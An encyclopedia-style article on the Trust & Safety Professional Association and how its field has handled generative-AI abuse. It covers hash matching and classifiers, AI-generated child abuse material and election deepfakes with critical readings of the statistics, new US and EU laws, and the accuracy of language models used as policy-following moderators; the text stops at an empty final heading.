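# The Trust & Safety Professional Association and Generative-AI Abuse

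## The association and its work before generative AI

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) is a non-profit membership body for people who work in trust and safety (T&S), the setting and enforcing of rules against abuse on online services. It launched in June 2020 and has run an annual conference, TrustCon, since 2022, now held in San Francisco. By the second TrustCon, in July 2023, generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) was one of the main topics. The profession developed its methods before then, and most of them depend on someone having already seen the offending item or something much like it.

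Content moderation gets most of the public attention, but T&S staff also investigate fraud, answer law enforcement requests and build the software that applies the rules. TSPA's *About Us* puts the worldwide workforce at more than 100,000.

### One post, from report to appeal

TSPA's *Content Moderation Simulation* is an online exercise of 20 invented cases. In the last case, a user posts a photo of a rat with a caption comparing people of a certain race to rats. Suppose another user reports this post on a large platform.

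The platform has already written the relevant rule, usually in two versions, a public overview for users and an internal document with the exact conditions for each decision. The rat post falls under hate speech. The internal version has to specify details such as whether a joke of this kind counts, or a post that repeats the image to condemn it.

The report then joins a queue. Software can merge it with other reports of the same post, detect the caption's language to route the case to a suitable reviewer, and rank it by how likely and how severe the violation looks. The software may also have found the post before any user did. TSPA's *Uses of Automated Systems* cites Facebook's report for the second quarter of 2021, in which automated systems accounted for more than 90% of the company's action in areas such as hate speech before users saw the content. This figure excludes violating posts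 that Facebook missed.

A human reviewer now opens the post and compares the picture and caption with the internal rule. This is harder than it sounds. People who take the simulation, which uses toned-down examples, score 63% on average. If the reviewer finds a violation, the platform can delete the post, label it, show it to fewer people, or suspend or ban the account. It may also report threats of real violence to the police.

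The person who posted the photo can then appeal. Some platforms also let the person who reported it appeal if the post stayed up. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, appeal reviewers commonly use the same tools and structures as the first reviewer, which keeps decisions consistent but can repeat the original mistake. That mistake may be a false positive (action against a post that broke no rule) or a false negative (no action against one that did). Platforms seldom automate appeals beyond sorting them and deciding minor cases, because appeals are meant to catch errors made elsewhere and are too few to train a good model.

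### Founding, membership and money

TSPA grew out of a conference on content moderation. In spring 2017 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University in California, read a draft of the bill that became FOSTA, a US law on online sex trafficking, and concluded that its drafters did not know how internet companies moderated content. Goldman writes in *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* that it took ten months and more than 100 phone calls to organise an event where companies would give facts and figures on the record. A dozen companies presented in February 2018, and more than 200 people came. The attendees clearly enjoyed meeting one another, and Goldman wanted a way to keep them in touch.

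An established professional association paid Goldman for a market analysis but decided not to pursue the idea immediately. Goldman went ahead with Clara Tsao, who had worked on content moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, who had spoken for Pinterest at the 2018 event. Tsao incorporated TSPA in November 2019. At the public launch on 17 June 2020, *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues, 2020) named twelve founding supporters, including Facebook, Google, Twitter, Airbnb, Cloudflare and the Wikimedia Foundation, and said the association would not lobby for them or anyone else.

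Membership is for individuals. Anyone whose daily work is developing or enforcing rules on acceptable content or behaviour may join, from front-line moderators to vice-presidents. Students may also join, as may former practitioners looking for a T&S job. People in universities and civil society whose work relates to the field may join as affiliates. TSPA's *Become A Member* excludes staff in sales, marketing, partnerships and business development, as well as government employees. Individual dues are $250 a year, with discounts based on where a member lives and works, according to TSPA's *Become Part of Our Community*.

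Companies can instead pay to become annual corporate supporters, which lets their T&S employees join free. Employees who leave the company keep their membership for the rest of the year. Firms that sell moderation software or other T&S tools do not qualify because, according to TSPA, their staff often fall outside its definition of a practitioner.

TSPA also receives income from conference sponsors, and its founding supporters began with three-year commitments, according to TSPA's *Founding Supporters*. Employers therefore help fund the professional body for the people who enforce their rules. No single employer appears to dominate the funding. Impala, a site that compiles data on non-profits, lists revenue of about $3 million and expenses of $3.3 million for the 2024 filing year, with no single funder supplying half the revenue or more.

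Charlotte Willner has been executive director since 2020, and TSPA's *Our Team* still listed her in that role in June 2026. She built Facebook's first safety operations team and later ran T&S operations at Pinterest. Del Harvey, who founded Twitter's T&S team and led it for 13 years, chairs the board. Harvey took over from Cai in 2025, as TSPA's *Passing the Torch* announced.

TSPA's sister body, the Trust & Safety Foundation, launched on the same day, and Willner was appointed to lead both. TSPA serves practitioners, and its founders told Techdirt that it was comparable to the American Bar Association for lawyers. The Foundation supports research and tries to improve understanding of the field among people outside it. TSPA is therefore a 501(c)(6), the US category for business and professional associations, while the Foundation began as a project of an existing charity and is now a 501(c)(3)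 charity itself. The Foundation's money has also come from other sources, including $2 million from the outsourcing company Cognizant at the start and a $350,000 grant in June 2023, recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *Trust and Safety Foundation* (2023). One of its current projects maps the software tools that T&S teams use and need.

### TrustCon and the other channels

TrustCon is a three-day conference, and a programme committee selects from the proposals submitted. In 2025 it had 298 speakers, who gave 69 presentations, 42 panels and 21 workshops and roundtables. Government staff cannot join TSPA, but regulators and vendors attend the conference.

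Attendance at TrustCon, TSPA's conference, rose by roughly 70% between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off. KPMG's *Highlights from TrustCon 2023* (2025), a summary by consultants who attended, reports over 800 people at the second conference. TSPA's *TrustCon 2025* (2025) reports 1,384 people from more than 400 companies. For July 2026, TSPA counted more than 1,350 people from nearly 450 companies, while the technology journalist Larry Magid reported nearly 1,400 people in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (2026).

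Two regional summits began in 2023, in Dublin on 31 May and in Singapore on 11 October. Local members plan them, and TSPA's *Past Events* presents regional concerns as their sole purpose. In May 2026, TSPA limited the Dublin summit to members and replaced its broad panels with closed-door discussion.

Between conferences, TSPA runs talks and workshops, mostly online. In August 2023, a vice-president of ActiveFence, a company that sells moderation technology, gave an open talk on training language models to detect hate speech and harassment. According to TSPA's *Past Events*, the autumn 2026 programme included a crisis simulation in which teams made decisions under legal and political pressure. In another workshop, repeated from that year's TrustCon, participants played the sales, legal and product departments of a fictional platform with too few T&S staff. A separate series was about how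 employers should measure moderators' wellbeing, and its first session covered generative AI as one source of strain.

The public record of this work is patchy. At Goldman's 2018 conference, companies described their practices on the record and on a live stream, whereas TSPA now bars the press from some conference sessions and limits others to members. Magid found many of the 2026 sessions off limits. Some sessions run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what they hear but not attribute it to a speaker or an organisation. An agenda is good evidence of what TSPA offered, but poor evidence of what a speaker said and no evidence that a company adopted anything afterwards. Attendees' accounts help, but each covers only the handful of sessions its writer chose or could get into, and some of the writers have services to sell.

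### What the curriculum teaches about automation

The curriculum is open to everyone. TSPA members write it as volunteers for new practitioners, start-ups building a first T&S team and curious outsiders. Its chapter "Automated Systems and Artificial Intelligence", by Maggie Engler, Jeff Lazarus and James Gresham, is the best guide to the tools the profession had before generative AI. Two of those tools matter for what came later.

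The first is hash matching. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The platform computes the hash of each new upload and looks for it in a list of hashes of items already known to break the rules. Comparing hashes is far quicker than comparing whole images or videos, so the platform can check every upload.

TSPA's *Common Automation Models* distinguishes two kinds of hash. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel produces a different fingerprint, so only exact copies match. With a perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA, similar images get similar fingerprints, so a resized copy can still match. But a perceptual hash can also reveal information about the original image, and an attacker can sometimes craft a file whose fingerprint matches another file's, either to hide forbidden material or to trick innocent users into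 posting something that triggers a penalty.

Hash matching is best known for its use against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A known abuse image is unacceptable on a service in almost any context, so a match needs little interpretation and spares a reviewer from having to look at the image. Platforms also share the work through hash databases kept by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

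The aftermath of the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, illustrates the reach and limits of automated matching. In the following days, Facebook removed 1.5 million re-uploads of the gunman's video, blocking 1.2 million at upload and removing the other 300,000 after they had reached the site. Users made more than 800 distinct edits of the footage within days, and YouTube reported that added logos or a change of size made copies harder to detect. These were all versions of one video, whereas a newly made image has no original on any list. Synthetic CSAM, which is made or altered with AI, would expose this gap from 2023.

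The second tool is the classifier, a model that assigns items to categories. It can handle new content that resembles content people have already seen. To build one, a platform has reviewers label sample posts as, say, "abusive" or "not abusive", and the model learns to approximate their decisions. It then gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, which represents its confidence that the post belongs to the category.

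The platform then sets thresholds for acting on the scores. In TSPA's example, it automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. Lowering a threshold catches more hate speech but also more innocent posts, and raising it does the reverse. In practice, the choice of thresholds may depend as much on how many reviewers are available as on principle.

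The chapter describes several ways automated moderation fails. Facebook's system once mistook pictures of onions for nude bodies. In March 2021, a Twitter bug suspended users for up to 12 hours for writing the word "Memphis", an error on a scale no human moderator could match. Classifiers also tend to make more mistakes about the groups that suffer hate speech, because posts discussing hate speech use much the same words as hate speech itself. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. For example, one that detects spam by the format of the sender's address will fail as soon as the spammer changes addresses. Because abuse keeps changing, every model of this kind needs fresh labels and regular retraining.

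Engler, Lazarus and Gresham therefore recommend letting software decide alone when its confidence is extremely high, and using it to group and rank the remaining cases for people. They recommend less automation for appeals, quality checks and decisions that someone needs explained. For example, police who receive a report of a credible death threat need to know the specific behaviour behind it, and a score is of little use to them.

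The chapter's pages on uses, common models and challenges do not mention generative AI. One passage describes research "as of 2022", and the platform statistics date from 2021. The closest reference is a remark about transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, as tools for analysing language. The pages also omit prompted classification, in which a platform gives a language model the written policy and asks whether a post breaks it.

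The volunteers had not filled the gap elsewhere by August 2026 either. TSPA's list of authors at that time covered 13 chapters, on subjects from transparency reporting to safety by design (building protections into a product before release), and none was devoted to generative AI. Volunteers had revised the chapter on policy, which was in its second version, but the list showed no second version of the chapter on automation.

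## AI-generated abuse images and election deepfakes, from 2023

TSPA's first Dublin summit, in May 2023, included a half-hour session on generative AI and child sexual abuse. The session description, TSPA's *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse and Exploitation*, separates the risks of content (forbidden material such as CSAM, sexualised images of minors and instructions for abuse) from those of conduct (other ways an offender can use AI while abusing a child). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects abuse reports in the US, has since seen both. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes offenders who use AI to set up fake accounts and approach children, and others who, when a child refuses to send a nude photo, generate one and use it for blackmail.

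AI-generated abuse images undermine hash matching, because a new image is not on any hash list until someone finds it, confirms that it is illegal and adds it. By then, its maker may have generated hundreds more. Perceptual hashes may still catch a known abuse image that an offender has lightly altered with AI. For new images, platforms can fall back on classifiers, which make errors. The alternative is for the companies that build and distribute models to prevent those models from producing the images.

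### Nine commitments

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, spent about a year working out what those companies should do. It worked with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network of people who work on responsible technology. Together they produced nine voluntary safety-by-design principles, three each for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. Google and Amazon were among the companies that signed in 2024. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, went through the principles at TrustCon on 23 July 2024, in a session published as Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024).

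During development, the developer searches its training data for CSAM, removes and reports what it finds, and avoids collecting data from sites known to host such material. A model trained on adult sexual images and ordinary photos of children can still combine the two, so the developer has to address that combination as well. The developer also red-teams the model while building it and fixes the problems this reveals, although the law limits such testing for CSAM. It also builds in provenance, a signal in each output that identifies it as AI-made, which can help police tell a generated picture from a photo of a child who needs rescuing. Portnoff warned that provenance would not solve every problem and that it has to survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

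At release, the company checks users' prompts and the images the model generates, and gives users a way to report what gets through. Sites that host other people's models evaluate each model before listing it and remove any later found to produce abuse images. Developers also record the child-safety measures they took, ideally in the model card, the document that usually accompanies a released model.

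In the maintenance stage that follows, platforms and search engines remove tools offenders have built for abuse, including services that turn a child's ordinary photo into a nude. Companies fund research as offenders change their methods. They also keep fighting conventional CSAM on their own services, because the same offenders often deal in both conventional and AI-generated material.

### What Google and Invoke had done by July 2024

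Emily Cashman Kirstein represented Google's child safety policy team, and Devon Hopkins represented Invoke, which sells image-generation software built on openly licensed models. OpenAI also had a panellist, but Thorn's published transcript omits their answers.

Invoke had signed only a couple of weeks earlier but could already describe two measures. With Thorn's help, it had compiled hashes of models that offenders use to make CSAM. Its software refuses to load these models and points users who try to a self-help programme. Hashing models is a clever use of an old tool, because one model file can produce any number of new images, but the file circulates in copies. Because the list misses newly made models, Invoke also writes standard metadata into every image. This helps NCMEC notice when an unfamiliar model starts appearing in abuse material, so that platforms can add it to their lists.

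Google also made quick progress, but it had largely been doing the work already. Kirstein described a single policy covering everything from CSAM to grooming, checks on prompts and outputs, and a reporting channel for users, and said Google had had these "from the beginning". Signing the commitments brought the teams behind this work more attention from senior management, but it is hard to see from Kirstein's account what else it changed at Google.

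Getting agreement was hard at Google. The company develops models, hosts data, and runs a search engine and a video platform, so nearly every department had a stake. Kirstein and a small group went from one product area to the next and then through several leadership forums. Keeping up with the technology was also hard. Google lists all its child-safety requirements for generative AI on one internal page, which its trust and safety policy team updates, and has built them into the approval process for new products.

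Invoke is far smaller, and its difficulties lay mostly outside the company. It had helped start a coalition of open-source image-generation businesses, which was considering whether to remove images of children from training data altogether. A model trained without such images has great trouble generating a child in a sexual scene, but it also can't illustrate a children's book, and no single person in an open-source community can decide whether to accept that trade-off. Hopkins also said that people in meetings readily agree to safety work, but that it then loses out to other projects unless someone has written it into the company's formal goals.

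The coalition had not settled the training-data question. Users can easily strip the metadata from an image, and Hopkins had found no strong watermark that preserved the image quality Invoke's business customers insist on. Hopkins asked anyone in the room who knew of one to get in touch. Theodora Skeadas of All Tech Is Human, who had worked on Twitter's transparency reports, raised the weakness of voluntary promises. Skeadas pointed out that Twitter had since ended its programme for sharing data with researchers on state-backed influence operations. Neither Google nor Invoke gave figures for prompts blocked, models refused or images that got through.

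### How much synthetic CSAM there is

*The Surge of GenAI-Produced CSAM in APAC* (2024), TSPA's description of a session at its Singapore summit on 7 October 2024, states that Avi Jager would present research on more than 1,000 cases of synthetic CSAM from around the world, over 90% of which originated in Japan. The description does not include Jager's employer or how the researchers chose their cases, so it is unclear from the description whether the research came from a company that sells detection services.

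That omission matters more than the size of the sample. If the researchers had drawn 1,000 cases at random from all synthetic CSAM, the margin of error on a 90% share would be about two percentage points, but nobody has a list of all synthetic CSAM to draw from. The session was advertised as a look inside the hidden marketplaces where people trade this material, and a team that collects cases in Japanese marketplaces will mostly find Japanese cases, even in a large sample. Jager also planned to discuss gaps in Japanese law. If those gaps let sellers operate more openly in Japan, their material would be easier to find than material from countries where sellers hide. It is also unclear whether "originated" refers to the maker, the server or the language of the forum. Although the figure is decent evidence of a substantial Japanese trade, it is weak evidence of Japan's share of the global trade.

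NCMEC's annual count is much better known, and at first sight alarming. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC now breaks down the 2025 total:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users putting a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
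| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and adding a prompt to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Scanning training data greatly inflates the count. Amazon had checked billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and reported every possible match. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false positives, meaning the images were not CSAM of any kind. It confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports and retracted the rest. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is around 400,000, roughly six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times. Those 400,000 reports are about 2% of the 21.3 million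 reports of all kinds in NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

For months, newspapers treated 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as a wave of AI-made abuse images, until Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) exposed Amazon's role that January. Nearly 80% of those reports involved no AI-generated CSAM, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. A letter published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society blames much of the misunderstanding on NCMEC's reporting form, where companies ticked the same box for old material found in training data, a new AI-made image or a typed request that produced nothing.

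Companies' flags also err in the opposite direction, by missing AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files flagged just over 11,000. The reporting form has let companies flag individual files since October 2023. The staff's count is probably the better guide to how much AI-made material reaches NCMEC. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

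Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, assess the material itself. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, still a small share of all the CSAM the analysts dealt with. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Video accounted for the entire increase. AI-made videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, as Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* reported, and analysts put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category.

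The IWF found 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because 2025 was a low year for stills. The IWF's totals imply about 7,000 in 2024, which the first six months of 2026 nearly matched. British children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves, with 420 reports in the first half of 2026 against 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

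### Election deepfakes

Later that afternoon in Singapore, a panel discussed generative AI and election disinformation. TSPA's *Generative AI and Election Narratives* (2024) lists speakers from platforms, research and fact-checking, and the session ran under the Chatham House Rule. Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and many governments and experts expected large numbers of deepfakes.

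The expected flood of election deepfakes does not appear in any count published since. The most cited count, reported in May 2025 by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, found 215 instances across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. India and the United States had the most, with 30 each, and a fifth of the countries had none. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, summarises the study.

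Fewer than 215 of the incidents in the IPIE's tally were deceptive deepfakes. CIVICUS calls all 215 deepfake disinformation, but its summary also classes 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates as beneficial, including uses of AI for civic outreach or accessibility. The tally may also miss some incidents, because it depends partly on what journalists covered, and some countries with few recorded cases had little press coverage. Nobody could identify the source of the content in 46% of cases.

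In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a different collection for the Knight Institute, 78 cases from *WIRED* magazine's tracker of political AI content. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them, so AI-made campaign videos shouldn't all be treated as attacks. But reporters had picked the cases, which makes the even split weak evidence about election AI in general. Both counts also give a clip that fooled millions the same weight as one that hardly anyone saw. Meta's figure comes closer to measuring scale, at least on its own platforms, where AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed. Other large platforms published nothing comparable.

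Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued in 2023 that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. In their view, demand limits misinformation more than supply does, so making it easier to produce changes little, and a realistic fake persuades few people who weren't already inclined to believe it. CIVICUS concludes that they were right. But it also lists unusual preparations for 2024, from new platform rules to fact-checking partnerships, so the low counts could reflect those preparations, a threat that was small to begin with, or both.

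There is less evidence from 2025. CIVICUS found no comprehensive data on that year's elections, because news coverage had declined. It cites a review by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, which concluded that AI strengthened existing influence operations rather than acting as a separate force. That is consistent with the evidence from 2024, but with fewer reporters covering the subject, a low count of reported cases in 2025 would be weak evidence that few occurred.

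Altay and Mercier returned to the subject in 2025, arguing that worry about elections had drawn attention away from fake nudes, which mostly target women and can drive them out of public life.

### Intimate deepfakes and the new laws

TSPA held an online session for members on non-consensual intimate imagery on 26 August 2025. The presenters used intelligence from more than 1,000 online communities that share this imagery to show how offenders move between platforms. TSPA recommended the session to staff whose policies and operations were about to change because of the Take It Down Act.

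The Act became US law on 19 May 2025. It immediately made knowingly publishing NCII, real or synthetic, a federal crime, but gave platforms a year to prepare, as IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to request removal and, within 48 hours of a valid request, take down the image and any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties and set them out when the deadline arrived (FTC, 2026). They apply to sites and apps that provide a forum for users' own content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), and each violation can cost $53,088. In May 2026, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported.

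Hash matching works well for this duty because a victim's report gives the platform an original to match. The FTC encourages platforms to share the hashes with NCMEC and with StopNCII.org, a similar service for adults, so that other sites can block the same picture. But if someone runs the victim's photo through the tool again, the victim has to find the new image and file another request.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The main targets are "nudification" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from offering systems intended to make such material. It also bars them from offering a general image generator if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has not taken reasonable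 steps to prevent it. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material.

The regulation's examples of reasonable steps include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Much of this matches the voluntary commitments Google and Invoke described in 2024. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a company that neglects these steps now risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. On the same day, generative AI systems already on the EU market before August 2026 had to start marking their output as AI-made in machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The scope of that exception will depend partly on whether anyone has found the watermark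 Hopkins was looking for.

App stores and search engines are the main routes to nudification apps, and the EU is pursuing them under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. On the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. An analysis that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU that afternoon. It also found that the sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

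## Language models as content moderators, from 2024

At TrustCon 2025, Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti taught T&S staff to write rules for a language model to apply, and TSPA repeated the workshop for members that November. Willner had led T&S at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti had led the civic integrity product team at Facebook. According to TSPA's *Writing Policy for Prompted Classification LLMs*, participants heard a short overview of an open model called CoPE, practised writing policy for it and competed to become the "Labeling Guru". CoPE comes from Zentropi, the company where both instructors work.

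They taught prompted classification, in which a large language model (LLM) applies the written policy directly. A platform can then change a rule by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier.

### Rewriting a vague rule

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, gives a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" as an example of a vague rule. A model can apply it only by relying on general associations about what sounds offensive. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) also warn in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that without a definition of protected groups, a model may get the groups wrong, for example by overlooking gender or protecting hobbyists.

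They advise defining the terms first, then splitting the rule into narrow categories and listing what each one excludes before what it includes. The part of a hate speech policy that deals with dehumanising language might then read:

> A protected class is a group defined by race, ethnicity, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation, but not by politics, job or hobby. Text is a violation if it states or implies that members of a protected class are less than human, for example by comparing them to animals, even as a joke. Text that repeats a dehumanising comparison in order to condemn it is not a violation.

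The rewritten rule prohibits the caption in TSPA's simulation that compared people of a certain race to rats, but allows a post that quotes the caption to condemn it. It is also narrower than the original rule. A post calling the same people lazy is offensive but does not treat them as less than human, so a platform that wants to remove it needs another rule.

The platform then sends the policy and a post to CoPE, which returns 1 for a violation or 0 for none. Staff who know the policy well label a sample of posts and compare their labels with the model's. A mismatch can mean that the model or the staff member erred, or that the rule is ambiguous. The staff revise the policy and run the sample again.

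Zentropi's team quickly located ambiguities in a policy by asking an LLM to reword it without changing its meaning, labelling the same posts under both versions, and reading only the posts whose labels differed.

### How CoPE learned to follow a policy

The first CoPE has 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which its makers say is about 1% of the size of the largest models. It runs on a single graphics processor and returns a result in under a fifth of a second. Its small size matters because Willner and Chakrabarti concluded in 2024 that general-purpose LLMs were too slow and expensive for live moderation.

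Zentropi trained Gemma 2, an open Google model, on policies that contradict one another. In each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. In some areas it added variants that differed only in a definition or a protected group. The same post therefore appeared in training with opposite labels, so a model that had learned only which posts look bad would fail. A tool running on GPT-4 produced most of the labels, and people checked the disputed cases.

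The team tested CoPE on posts and policies it had held back from training. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really violate the policy) and recall (the share of violations the model flags) and is low if either is low. On hate speech, CoPE scored 91% and GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 87%. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o 30%. Both scored 88% on self-harm.

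Zentropi wrote these policies and decided which labels were correct, so the scores measure agreement with Zentropi's own interpretation of the policies. On Ethos, a hate speech test built by other researchers, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%. The report gives no scores for drug sales or violent threats, although it lists both among the areas tested. On a later Zentropi test, CoPE's lowest score was 68%, for drugs.

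### Newer open models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, its own open policy-following model, in 2025. It reasons step by step before answering, which makes it slower than CoPE but lets moderators read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce and speed matters less. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

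OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in February 2025 to build shared safety tools. ROOST runs a community for people using such models and hosts a library of ready-made policies, including one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. The second CoPE became part of that community in May 2026. It has 25 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time, which keeps it fast.

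Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* compares the new model with 17 others, averaging results over the seven areas. The last column below recalculates the average without toxicity.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B (text only) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CoPE-A (the first CoPE) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
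| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from the toxicity policy, which Zentropi defines unusually narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation of that policy, but only 41% of its flags were correct. The test is fair because these models are meant to follow unusual definitions, but a platform with conventional rules should not expect the same advantage. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, does badly because it can't easily adopt a different list.

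OpenAI's own *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives much lower accuracy figures, 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller. The test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right under all of them. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%.

Exceptions are a more serious difficulty. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name every rule that a chatbot conversation broke. When the rules were independent, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the list exactly right in 38.6% of cases. With exceptions and conditions added, that fell to 2%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, fell from 54% to 35.3%. LLMs wrote the conversations and the policies, so these percentages are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary posts. The drop still matters, because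 real moderation policies are full of exceptions. gpt-oss-safeguard recovered to 42.3% when asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, which suggests that platforms should split up long policies.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, violate its policy. A model that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 innocent posts makes 9,500 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so only about 16% of its flags are right. If the platform cuts the false-flag rate to 1%, the wrong flags fall to 9,900 and the share of correct flags rises to about 49%. Because violations are so rare, even a small error rate on innocent posts can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

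Precision on a test set full of violations is a poor guide to precision on a platform's own traffic. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several models Bluesky's policy. The best, Google's Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful or sensitive. On 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe, its precision was 0.55 and its recall 0.67. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the safe posts.

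Bluesky's existing system wrongly flagged none of the random posts but caught only 12% of the violations. The LLM was the better detector, though the recall figures are based on only about 27 unsafe posts, labelled by researchers who were not professional moderators. Giving the models detailed rules instead of bare category labels helped, roughly halving the number of posts they flagged.

In the 1,000,000-post example, the platform could send all 59,000 flagged posts to people, who would then review 6% of the posts instead of all of them. It could also pass the flagged posts to a second model. If that model had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, about 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. Real models probably share many mistakes, since Majumdar and colleagues found that different models usually give a post the same label.

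### The effect of punctuation

A platform must also consider how it words the policy. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify on 2,115 playlist requests labelled by moderators. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policies in several styles and file formats. Policies organised with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and wordy ones the lowest.

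Changing the punctuation and shortening the text produced almost identical overall accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but the two versions led to different answers for some of the same requests. A platform that checks only overall accuracy will therefore miss such differences in the decisions individual users receive.

Adding facts and examples made policies longer but generally improved accuracy, more in some categories than others. The experiment used one small model on one kind of text, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models, but new wording still needs to be tested. Zentropi advises customers moving to CoPE-B to rework policies they had tuned for the first version and to reset their confidence thresholds.

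Palla and colleagues recommend testing many wordings before release and logging every change to the prompt, with the reason for it. They acknowledge that documenting changes as small as a comma would be a burden.

### What 43 specialists expected

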